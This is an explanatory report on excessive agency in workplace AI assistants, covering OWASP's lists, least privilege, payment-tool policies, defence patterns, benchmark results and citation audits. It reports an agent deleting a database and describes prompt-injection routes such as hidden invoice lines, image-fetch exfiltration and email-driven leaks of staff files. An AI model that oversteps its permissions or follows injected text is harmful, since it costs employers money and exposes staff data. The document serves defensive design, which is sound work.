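OWASP treats improper output handling as a separate weakness from excessive agency. It occurs when software doesn't check or clean a model's output before using it. For example, the assistant's answer might contain computer code, which the claims page runs instead of displaying as text. The page can then cause harm even though the assistant has no tool for running code.

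One way to distinguish excessive agency from an output-handling fault is to ask whether a well-formed request could do the same harm. A well-formed request to cancel leave could, so that fault is excessive agency. The claims page has an output-handling fault because the answer would have been harmless if the page had displayed it properly.

This test doesn't settle every case. OWASP's examples of excessive functionality include an extension that should run one specific command but fails to block others, which is also a failure to check outputs. PAY-02, in which the payment tool accepts an account number from the model, is just as ambiguous because developers could fix it either by removing the account number from the request or by comparing it with the approved claim. The choice of heading matters little as long as one person is responsible for the fix.

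### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency has moved up in each edition of OWASP's list. *LLM08*, the entry in the first edition, already had the same three causes.

| Edition | Rank | Main changes to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| First (2023) | 8 | |
| 2025 | 6 | The definition adds "manipulated" outputs. The triggers add compromised agents that work with the assistant. Human approval is for high-impact actions instead of all actions. |
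| 2026 | 3 | The entry refers readers to a separate OWASP list for agents. |

The 2025 edition also made the email example more serious. The malicious message now makes the assistant steal sensitive information, rather than send spam from the user's mailbox as in the first edition.

Requiring approval only for high-impact actions was a sensible change, because constant requests cause approval fatigue. But OWASP gives only examples of these actions, such as deleting a user's documents, so each employer has to set its own threshold.

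The definition seems unchanged in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes the new entry in almost the same words as the 2025 definition and gives the same causes, and Citadelo finds that the recommended remedies changed little. The higher rank therefore probably reflects changes in how organisations use language models, not a new understanding of the fault. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began. By 2026, agents that could remember earlier work, use files and carry out multi-step tasks had become the norm.

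OWASP also counted incidents for the first time in 2026, so that year's ranks are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Excessive agency rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list.

An employer can't judge its own risk from these ranks. An assistant that can only search policies is no more dangerous than it was in 2023 just because other organisations now let theirs run commands and manage databases. Adding a payment tool would raise the employer's risk immediately, regardless of the ranks in the next edition.

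### Least privilege and least agency

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. It works well for the administrator's account behind the leave-balance tool but helps less with autonomy, because an assistant can make too many decisions while using only the access it needs.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant for "two weeks in August that suit the team". In one design, it suggests some dates and files a request after she chooses. In another, it picks the dates and files the request at once. Both designs use the same tools and permissions, but in the second the assistant makes a choice that the employee would normally make.

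The principle of least agency covers this difference. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists it among the steps OWASP advises, along with limits on what agents can do and human approval for sensitive, irreversible actions. Under this principle, the employer also has to ask how many steps the assistant may take from one request, which choices it may make along the way, and whether the job needs an agent at all. A "pay" button on the claims page needs much the same access to the payment program as the assistant does, but a person decides when to press it.

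How easily an action can be reversed is a useful guide to how much agency to allow the assistant. An employee can withdraw a leave request if the dates are wrong, and finance can sometimes recall a payment. Nobody can undo the disclosure once an outsider has read an email, so the assistant should have the least freedom when emailing outsiders, even if the message costs nothing to send.

OWASP published its separate list for agents in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to examine agent security in more depth. The new list has separate entries for several ways an agent can do damage, including hijacked goals, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and "rogue agents" that conceal things or act on their own initiative.

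Invicti reports that the 2026 edition of the older list distinguishes a model that is a component of an application from one that is an actor, with tools, memory between sessions and effects on other systems. The invented assistant moves money and changes HR records, so its owner should consult both lists.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the "Replit meltdown", in which a coding agent deleted a database in July 2025, as an example of a rogue agent. Calling an agent "rogue" focuses attention on why it misbehaved, which is hard to establish and harder to prevent. Treating the incident as excessive agency is simpler. Whatever led the agent to delete the database, it could do so only because it had been given access. If its task didn't require deletion, that access was excessive from the start. If the task did require deletion, the question is why nobody had to approve it.

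### Leaks, wrong amounts and combined permissions

Even an assistant that can only read may have agency worth limiting. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a case in which hidden prompts made an assistant silently extract data. They list it under hijacked goals, which describes what happened to the model but does not explain how an assistant without a "send" tool can send anything.

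Information may leave the organisation through the software around the model. Some chat windows automatically fetch an outside resource, such as a picture, when an answer refers to one, and the request can carry that information. Invicti reports that the 2026 list now covers this under improper output handling. Automatic fetching is also a surplus function if staff don't need outside pictures in answers about leave.

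The system as a whole can therefore do more than read data, even if every tool on the list is read-only. When the employer records what its assistant can do, it should include the software that displays the answers. Infosecurity Magazine reports similar advice from OWASP on prompt injection, which is to limit both what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

A payment of the wrong amount may involve no excessive agency. Suppose an employee files a claim for a £48 taxi but types £480, and her manager approves it without looking at the receipt. The employee then asks the assistant for the money, and it pays £480. The model requested payment of the right claim, the payment program paid the approved sum to the right person, and the amount was under the £500 limit. The model's output was not faulty, so removing some of the assistant's functions would not address the mistake. The same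 error would have happened with a "pay" button. The employer needs a better check when managers approve claims.

If the claim correctly says £48 but the model writes £480 in the tool call, the cause is excessive functionality. A tool that pays approved claims doesn't need to accept an amount from the model, because the claim already contains it. The bank statement would look the same if the claim itself had wrongly said £480, so an investigator needs the log and the approved claim to tell the two cases apart.

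Combined permissions are harder to judge. Suppose the employer extends its assistant with three more abilities, each for a good reason:

- It can read an employee's incoming email, so that it can summarise her inbox.
- It can read confidential staff files, so that HR officers can ask about contracts.
- It can send email outside the company, so that employees can book training courses.

If an HR officer's assistant can read incoming messages, open sensitive staff files and send email, any stranger who can write to her puts those files at risk. The stranger's message could contain an instruction to email the files out, and the model could follow it. Removing any one of the three abilities closes this route. OWASP's mailbox assistant had much the same combination, but it plainly didn't need to be able to send email.

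A reviewer who checked the tools one at a time would approve all of them. Even checking every pair might miss the problem, because reading outsiders' email and confidential files is less alarming when nothing can leave the company. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, more than anyone will examine carefully. It is easier to mark each tool by whether it reads outsiders' text, reads confidential data or sends anything out, and then look for conversations where all three marks appear.

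The definition applies to this example if the employer compares the permissions with one task at a time. Neither summarising an inbox nor booking a course requires staff files. No single task needs all three abilities, so an assistant that has all of them in one conversation has excessive permissions, even though each is needed for some task.

But some tasks need the whole combination. To answer a former employee who emails about her final pay, the assistant has to read her message, look at a confidential file and send a reply. All of this access is necessary, but the employer can still reduce the assistant's autonomy by having an HR officer read and send each reply, or it can decide that the task is unsuitable for an assistant. If it does neither, it has accepted a serious risk.

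### Whether "excessive" means anything before an accident

A sceptic might object that people consider a permission a useful feature until it causes trouble, and only then call it excessive. If so, the definition doesn't help an employer decide what to allow.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues in ReversingLabs' article that a reviewer can inspect and approve ordinary software because its behaviour is fixed, but can't approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent produces it afresh each time it runs. He prefers systems that sense failures quickly, find the cause and adapt. He also thinks "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", pointed at the right thing, because restricting an AI system would limit its ability to find and close its own security gaps.

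Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes sign-in software, gives a good answer to the first part of this in the same article. Nobody can guarantee that a model won't be fooled, but permissions can limit what it does once fooled, and they can stay the same even when the model's behaviour varies. For example, an employer can be certain that the leave-balance account has no permission to change a record, even though it can't list every sentence its assistant might write about leave.

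Maccherone's argument about self-repair is more about which tasks to give an AI system than about what "excessive" means. An agent that repairs software needs permission to change code, so that permission isn't excessive, whereas an assistant that reports leave balances doesn't need it. Quick feedback is valuable for both, but it comes after the first failure, which is too late if the assistant has already disclosed a salary or emailed an outsider.

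The employer can measure a surplus in advance if it writes down the task narrowly enough to rule out some access. For the leave-balance tool, the task might be "tell a signed-in employee how many days of leave she has left, counting leave already booked", which requires one person's balance and no right to change anything. A description such as "help staff with HR matters" is too broad because it could justify access to the entire HR system.

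To test whether the description is precise enough, two people can separately mark each of the account's permissions as necessary or unnecessary. If they agree on 19 out of 20, they can discuss the other one. If they agree on only 11, the description is too vague, and the employer should rewrite it before deciding which permissions to remove.

Logs can help reviewers find unnecessary permissions. If an account has 40 permissions and used only three in the past 90 days, the other 37 are worth checking. Some may still be necessary, such as the right to read carried-over leave, which might be needed only in January. Frequent use doesn't prove that a permission is necessary. For example, a tool that fetches whole personnel records might read salaries 4,000 times a month for a task that never requires them.

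A written task also protects against unfair hindsight. If the employer recorded beforehand why the task required a payment tool and what limits applied, it can see that the error in the £480 taxi payment came from the manager's approval, even though someone will probably say that the assistant should never have been able to pay claims. The employer may still withdraw the tool, but it will know that this wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

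The objection has more force for autonomy, because a task description doesn't determine how large a payment should be before somebody reviews it. That threshold depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose a review costs £2 of an officer's time and catches 65 per cent of wrong payments, and the employer never recovers the ones it misses. If one payment in 100 is wrong, reviews pay for themselves on payments above about £310. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the figure rises to about £3,100.

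On these illustrative assumptions, the £500 limit is right for an error rate of about one in 160. The employer can't know the true rate when it introduces the assistant, so the limit may turn out to be too high or too low. It can record the error rate it assumed, start with a low limit and adjust it as evidence comes in, so that it learns from small payments before it allows large ones.

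## Restricting which tools an assistant can use and how

The invented employer starts with a payment limit of £200 instead of £500. If a review still costs £2 and catches 65 per cent of wrong payments, this limit suits an error rate of about one payment in 65, a reasonably pessimistic guess for a new tool. How well the limit works depends on whether the employer writes it into the assistant's instructions or into the payment program.

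### Instructions and checks

An instruction such as "never pay more than £200" makes an overpayment less likely, but an ambiguous request or a hidden line in an invoice may outweigh it, because the model processes the instruction together with everything else in the prompt. If the payment program itself rejects any amount over £200, the limit holds whatever the model writes.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a model with and without software enforcement of a policy, using a benchmark of simulated airline customer service. With the airline's policy in its prompt but no enforcement, gemma-4-26B broke the policy in 234 of the 353 tool calls it made to change something (66.3 per cent). Yu and colleagues then placed a gate between the model and its tools to check each call against fixed rules drawn from the policy. With the gate, 3 of 116 such calls broke the policy (2.6 per cent).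 The model also completed more tasks (47.6 per cent, up from 39.2), perhaps because each refusal identified the rule it was based on and the model could correct its request.

The 66.3 per cent figure assumes a strict reading of one rule, in which the customer must confirm every change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the figure is 36.8 per cent. A larger model might also do better, but a higher price doesn't guarantee it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. The models refused between 38 and 100 per cent of the attacks, and the most expensive one refused only half.

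The employer should still put the limit in the instructions, so that the assistant doesn't promise payments that the software will refuse.

### The list of tools

The first restriction is an allowlist, which applies before the model writes a call. The application gives the model a list of the tools the employer has permitted and should refuse any call to a tool that isn't on it. The invented assistant's list has four tools, and the application can shorten it to the policy search alone when an employee asks about taxis.

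The list of permitted tools has to cover every way the assistant can take an action. Kodathala tested two agent frameworks with an external gateway that authorised tool calls. When the frameworks' own file, web and command tools were still switched on, the model used those, and its calls never went through the gateway. An employer that adopts a ready-made framework should find out which tools the framework switches on by default.

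It is also unwise to give a model both a powerful tool and a weaker one and rely on it to pick the weaker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each task comes with three ordinary tools and three with higher privileges, any of which can do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that six of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 per cent of the time across 544 scenarios, a result that appears to come from this benchmark.

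Single-purpose tools are safer than general ones. A tool that files a leave request for given dates is safer than one that updates the HR record, just as a tool that returns one leave balance is safer than one that returns the whole record. The employer has to build and maintain more tools this way, but each is short enough to check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other ways to apply least privilege, including allowing a tool only at steps that need it and limiting the values in each call, the data returned, and the authority one agent passes to another.

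### Whose permissions a call uses

When the leave tool requests a balance from the HR system, the HR system checks the permissions of the account making the request. In the simplest design, the assistant uses one shared service account for every employee. The HR system then can't identify which employee a request is for, so only the tool's own code keeps one employee from seeing another's balance. BAL-01 is the risk that this code fails. The HR system's log is also less useful, because it records the assistant as the requester every time.

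With delegated access, the employee signs in and the identity system gives the assistant a token. This short-lived credential lets the assistant act for her within stated limits, such as "read own leave balance". The HR system applies her permissions itself, so it rejects a faulty tool's request for a colleague's balance.

An assistant's access token should cover only those of the user's permissions that the task requires. An HR director can read every personnel file, but her assistant doesn't need that access to tell her how much leave she has left.

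Payments present the opposite problem, because the assistant can do something its user isn't allowed to do. Employees outside finance can't send money from the company's bank account, so they can't delegate that right, and some program has to hold it and use it on their behalf. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with less authority can get it to misuse the authority it has. To prevent this, the employer should give the right to the payment program, never to the assistant, and have the program check who is asking and whether that person is owed the money.

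Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, advise against running an agent through a shared service account or permanently under a person's identity. They recommend a separate identity for the agent, explicit delegation and credentials that the organisation can revoke. The paper offers a framework rather than a field study, but following its advice lets an investigator see whether an employee acted herself or the assistant acted for her.

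Kodathala's gateway ties each call to a person more tightly. Every user message carries a cryptographic signature, and a tool call is valid only for a limited time after a verified message, so a document that claims to come from the head of finance carries no authority. But Kodathala notes that this doesn't by itself constrain an injected instruction that runs under the user's own authority. The employee who pastes in the hotel invoice is honest and signed in, so the identity check would pass.

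### A policy for the payment tool

The values in a tool call are its arguments, and the fewer there are, the fewer the model can get wrong. The payment tool needs only a claim number. The payment program looks up everything else:

```
pay_claim(claim_number):
    employee = the person signed in to this session
    claim    = the expenses system's record for claim_number

    if there is no such claim             -> refuse
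    if claim.claimant is not employee     -> refuse
    if claim.status is not "approved"     -> refuse
    if claim.amount is more than £200     -> refuse, send to finance

    set claim.status to "being paid"
    account = employee's bank account in payroll
    pay claim.amount into account
```

Here are three calls from a session in which employee 1032 has signed in. All the details are illustrative.

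| Call | Record in the expenses system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `pay_claim(4471)` | Employee 1032, approved, £48 | The program pays £48 into her payroll account. |
| `pay_claim(4417)` | Employee 1320, approved, £95 | Refused. The model swapped two digits, and the claim belongs to a colleague. |
| `pay_claim(4502)` | Employee 1032, approved, £640 | Refused. The claim goes to a finance officer. |

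The hidden line in the hotel invoice no longer works, because the call has no field for an account number. The application should reject a call with an extra field rather than ignore the field, so that the attempt appears in the log. The invoice might still cause the model to request payment of the employee's own approved claim, which would pay her sooner than she asked.

Changing the claim's status addresses PAY-03, the double payment. If the model repeats its request, the claim is no longer "approved", so the program refuses. The program must check and change the status in a single step, or two requests that arrive together could both pass.

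The policy is only as reliable as the records it uses. If somebody changes an employee's bank details in payroll, the program will pay the new account without checking the change. The employer could send a claim to finance whenever the employee's account has changed in the past fortnight.

A limit on each payment also doesn't limit the total. An employee could split a £600 expense into three claims of £200, and an unforeseen fault could affect every payment in a day. Suppose 1,260 of the 1,500 monthly payments are for £200 or less and average £80, so the tool normally pays out about £4,800 each working day. The employer could set limits of £400 a month for each employee and £8,000 a day for the tool, and send anything above either limit to finance. The average employee makes less than one claim a month, so the monthly limit would affect few people, and a fault could cost no more than £8,000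 before a person looked at it.

Tools that only read data need rate limits too. Two thousand employees make about 4,000 leave lookups a month, or two each. A limit of 20 a day per person would rarely affect anyone, but it would stop a program from looking up everyone on the staff list.

### Approval and isolation

Some actions should wait for a person's approval. Google's *Controls* calls for the user's approval of any action that changes their data or is taken on their behalf, while OWASP advises reserving approval for high-impact actions. OWASP's narrower rule is better for an assistant in daily use because it causes less approval fatigue.

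An approval should cover one exact call. In Yu and colleagues' gate, a confirmation expires once the assistant has used it, so a failed attempt needs a new one. The gate takes its facts only from the user's messages and the tools' results, so the model can't get a call through by stating that the user has agreed. Similarly, when a finance officer reviews the £640 claim, the screen should show the amount and claimant from the expenses system, because a summary by the model could contain the error she is supposed to catch.

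If a call passes all these checks, the application runs it, ideally in a sandbox, where a program can reach only the files and network addresses its job requires. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider sandboxing good practice for every agent. The invented assistant doesn't run code that the model writes, but it does convert uploaded invoices into text. If a malformed file takes over a converter that has no network access or passwords, the converter can return false text but can't contact the payment program.

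### Keeping hostile text away from actions

All these checks examine a call that the model has already written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues look at an earlier stage, the design of the assistant itself. Their principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text may still do |
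|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results. | Affect the choice, if it is in the user's own message |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data. | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only, say, yes or no. | Get its own document misclassified |
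| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside data. Another reads the data, has no tools, and passes on placeholders. | Corrupt the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and ordinary software runs it. | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply. | Affect the step before the removal |

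Planning in advance would protect the invented assistant from an instruction planted on a policy page. If an employee asks about taxis, the assistant plans to search and then answer, and the page can't add a payment to that plan. Planning in advance would not help with the hotel invoice, because the employee pastes its text into her message, which the model reads before making the plan. The employer could have her upload the invoice as a separate file, which the model opens only after the plan is fixed.

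The argument for these patterns rests on how they work. The ten case studies illustrate designs but don't measure how often attacks succeed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models, and in exchange for the guarantees, their patterns deliberately prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks.

### Attack success and lost usefulness

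Most tests of software restrictions use AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings and office files. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal hidden in data the agent reads. Researchers count how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested rules that restrict which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. A rule might permit a Slack message only if it goes to Alice, and the system blocks any call that no rule permits. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data, and can propose changes as the work proceeds. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then compares the old and new rules, and the system requires approval for looser rules but applies stricter ones at once.

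With GPT-4o, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every looser rule to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was small.

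GPT-4o is now an old model, and Progent did less well in a newer test. Yu and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with gemma-4-26B. The attack success rate fell from 46.5 to 5.6 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 79.2 to 62.5 per cent. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient, so rules based on the request couldn't specify the right account.

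Yu and colleagues' gate takes its rules from the bank's written policy instead. It permits payments only to people whom the user has named or paid before. No attack succeeded in 288 cases, and the agent completed 70.8 per cent of ordinary tasks. But in one of the two bill tasks, the right account number appeared only in the bill, so the gate refused the genuine payment as well. Yu and colleagues built one of the two systems compared, so the comparison isn't neutral. The 16 banking tasks are also too few to be sure that their gate reduced usefulness.

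Other defences from 2026 have higher overheads. *SPA* (2026) combines advance planning with a check that stops untrusted data from being used as an argument in a sensitive call. *CT0* (2026) compares several guards, including one that uses fixed text patterns.

| Test | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, banking only, Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
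| Gate from written policy, banking only, Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Data check added to planning, *SPA* | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| Fixed patterns, *CT0* | 25% → 0% | 66% → 28% (during attacks) |

Only the two banking rows share a model and tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the defences overall. Each row does show what was lost by adding its restriction. *SPA*'s data check is hard to justify on these figures, because planning alone stopped all but four of 949 attacks, and adding the check to stop those four lost almost half of the useful work. An employer might still want the check for a tool that can transfer millions.

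A result of zero successful attacks also depends on the rules being complete. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's calls directly, as though the attacker controlled the model. The restrictions stopped most of these calls, but 18 attacks in 609 cases succeeded, four of them because the policy had left out a dangerous combination of tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticises Progent because its guarantees are only as good as its rules.

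### The Agent Control Standard

An employer with assistants from different suppliers may have to write the same rule several times, because each platform checks tool calls in its own way. The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to solve this. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the release of version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026. OWASP announced on 2 September that the standard's developers had donated it to OWASP's generative AI project.

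The standard defines hooks, which are points where an agent platform lets separate software step in. As OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* explains, it covers how platforms provide these hooks and how policies work through them, so that the same policy can run on different platforms. NHIMG's *Agent Control Standard v0.1.0 exposes the runtime governance gap* describes three layers:

- Instrument places hooks at events such as the start of a session, a tool call, a read or write to memory, and the creation of a sub-agent.
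- Trace records these events in formats that existing security monitoring can read.
- Inspect keeps a current inventory of the agent's models, tools, memory and knowledge sources.

The standard doesn't supply the rules, so the employer still has to decide, for example, that claims over £200 go to finance. The best place for that rule is the payment program, which applies it to every assistant and every "pay" button. Hooks are more useful for rules that no single tool can enforce. For example, a payment program has no record that the assistant has already read a stranger's email and a confidential file in the same conversation, but software that monitors every call could block the next message to an outsider.

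Before relying on the standard, an employer should test whether its platform can stop a tool call. The roadmap in a copy of the Agent Control Standard repository doesn't include an agent that supports denying and modifying actions until the third stage of development. Security companies also have a commercial interest in the standard. Fogel's employer, Pillar, is a founding contributor, and CIO Influence names Michael Bargury of Zenity as a co-creator. However, 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* says that no single company owns or controls it.

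Buyers should check which standard a supplier means by "ACS". Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and a similar purpose.

### Whether a restricted assistant is still useful

Restricting an assistant to a list of permitted calls may remove its main advantage, which is that it can handle requests nobody foresaw. Test results give this concern some support. When Yu and colleagues corrected a faulty rule that had let through 15 of 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, no attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent.

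The loss of legitimate work is greatest when the agent must get the name of a payee or recipient from a document. *ActGov* (2026) describes this case as particularly difficult for rule-based defences, because the same document may contain the attacker's instructions. A rule that stops the agent from acting on the document blocks both the attack and the task.

The expense tool avoids this problem because the employer already has each employee's account number in payroll. An assistant that paid suppliers' invoices would be harder to restrict, since a new supplier's account may appear only on its invoice. Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven payments that attackers wanted in AgentDojo's banking tasks, but it also blocked one legitimate first payment. The employer could have a person verify each new supplier's account once and let the assistant pay it from then on.

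The restrictions on the invented assistant cost little. Only 2,500 of its 50,000 monthly tool calls change anything. The £200 limit sends 240 payments a month to finance, about 11 each working day, and at £2 a review these cost £480. The other 47,500 calls search policies or look up leave balances, and the restrictions on them rarely hinder honest employees.

Badly written rules can make an assistant less useful than strict rules do. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn a shop's policy into rules, it converted "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two authentication tools, so nobody could have used the system. In a telecoms example, a faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that the benchmark had marked as successful.

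Replaying recorded calls through the new rules revealed the telecoms fault. The employer can do the same with last month's log before it switches a rule on. If the rule would have refused 300 payments and finance finds nothing wrong with 290 of them, the rule needs rewriting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of least privilege should measure these false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

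### What a permitted call can still do

The payment policy doesn't check whether a claim is honest, so the program will pay an inflated taxi fare if the manager has approved it. The program also has no way to check whether the employee asked for the payment or the model misunderstood her. That hardly matters when the money is hers, but it mattered a great deal in Yu and colleagues' banking tests, where the gate permitted payments to anyone the user had paid before. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, injected instructions led to such payments in 11 of 140 cases, for a total of $41,250, and the user had requested none of them.

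A permitted call can also contain text that it shouldn't, such as a mention of the employee's surgery in the notes box of a leave request. Rules about recipients and amounts don't catch this, and a rule that tried to judge free text would be as fallible as the model.

Tool calls that are each permitted can together do something nobody would have permitted, as when an assistant reads a confidential file and then sends an ordinary email. Kodathala acknowledges this limitation, which affects any system that checks calls one at a time. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as text that persuades an agent to choose one hotel over another when it may book either.

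The policy search can do harm even though it has the fewest permissions of any tool. It only reads published pages, so it would pass every check in this sequence. However, if it retrieved last year's page on carer's leave, the assistant could wrongly tell an employee that she doesn't qualify.

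## Auditing the sources an assistant cites

Suppose an assistant wrongly answers that carer's leave requires a year's service and links to a page with that rule. The link works, but HR replaced that page in January. The employee has more reason to believe this answer than one without a source.

A citation audit is a check, usually on a sample of answers, of whether the cited sources exist, are current and support what the assistant wrote. It can also cover missing citations and whether the model used the source at all. A citation can pass some of these checks and fail others:

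| Question | How the employer can check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Software looks up the document. | The link leads to a "Taxi Policy" that nobody wrote. |
| Is it the right version? | Software compares the dates on the page with the date of the question. | The page is last year's. |
| Does it support the claim? | A person reads the page. | The page gives 30 days and the answer gives 60. |
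| Does every material claim have a source? | A person lists the claims. | The answer mentions a £50 limit without a source. |
| Did the model use the source? | A tester changes the page in a test copy and asks again. | The answer stays the same. |

A claim is material if it could change what the employee does. The right version of a policy is usually the current one, but an employee who requests reimbursement in February for a trip in December may need the policy that applied in December.

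*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it suits the reader's purpose. It notes that the usual display of citations often establishes only that the source exists. An internal assistant can guarantee that every cited source exists if the application, not the model, creates each link from the identifier of a retrieved document.

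### Precision and recall

Two measures summarise how well citations support an answer. As Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe them, citation precision is the average correctness of the citations, and citation recall is the share of all statements that have an accurate citation. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved passages.)

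Suppose the employee who asked about a taxi home gets an answer with five claims:

| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer refunds taxis home after late client meetings. | Travel | Yes |
| The ride must start after nine in the evening. | Travel | Yes |
| She needs a receipt. | Receipts | Yes |
| She has 60 days to claim. | Claims | No, it says 30 days |
| Fares under £50 don't need her manager's approval. | None | |

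Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75 per cent. Three of the five claims have a supporting citation, so recall is 60 per cent.

The employer needs both figures because either one is easy to raise without improving the answer. If the assistant kept only its first citation, precision would rise to 100 per cent and recall would fall to 20 per cent. If it instead kept all its citations and added one to the Travel page for the remark that she had asked about a taxi, precision would rise to 80 per cent, even though that citation is useless to her. Wallat and colleagues warn that such low-value citations can heavily skew the results.

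Neither precision nor recall accounts for how much a claim matters. The 60-day deadline is the most harmful error in this answer, because she could lose the whole refund by relying on it, but both measures would be the same if the only wrong citation were the one for the receipt rule. An audit should therefore also record whether any material claim failed.

### Unsupported citations, from 2023 to 2026

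Early tests of language models' citations often found invented sources. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites work by Agrawal and colleagues in which the error rate for references fell from over 70 per cent with GPT-3 to under 50 per cent with GPT-4. Systems that search before they answer had a different weakness. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) reported that half of the responses from AI search engines lacked supportive citations and that a quarter of the citations they gave were irrelevant.

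Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research tools that answer from databases of cases and legal guidance. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Legally trained reviewers scored every response by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

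Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in just over one response in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so in one in three. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that that claim could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. If each claim independently had a 4 per cent chance of being unsupported, an answer with two claims would fail 8 per cent of the time and an answer with ten claims 34 per cent. An employer comparing two assistants should therefore report the failure rate per claim as well as per answer.

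*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and used an automated system called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported.

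More recent models seldom give dead links, but they still cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on writing research reports from the web. For the 11 commercial models, 94 to 100 per cent of links worked and 81 to 96 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases.

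The test may make the models look worse than they were. A language model compared each claim with the page and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, though the citation may not have been meant to cover all of them.

Those choices don't easily explain another result. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. The invented assistant usually makes only one or two searches per answer, so the figures near 80 per cent are more relevant.

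The old rates of invented references are therefore a poor guide to an assistant with retrieval. The finding that real sources often fail to support the claims has held up much better, but the tests differ too much to show whether the rate has improved. None of them measured an assistant that searches a few hundred pages of its own employer's policies. That task is easier than legal research, so the rate might be far below 20 per cent, but an employer can only find out by measuring its own assistant.

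### Did the model use the source?

A model may produce an answer from its training and then cite a passage that matches it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and helped produce it. A citation can therefore be correct but unfaithful, as when a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany cites a page that says so without having used it.

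An assistant may answer an HR question from general knowledge of what employers do, then cite a policy page that confirms the answer. The answer is correct under the current policy, but if the policy changes and HR publishes a new page, the assistant may keep giving the old answer and cite the new page for it.

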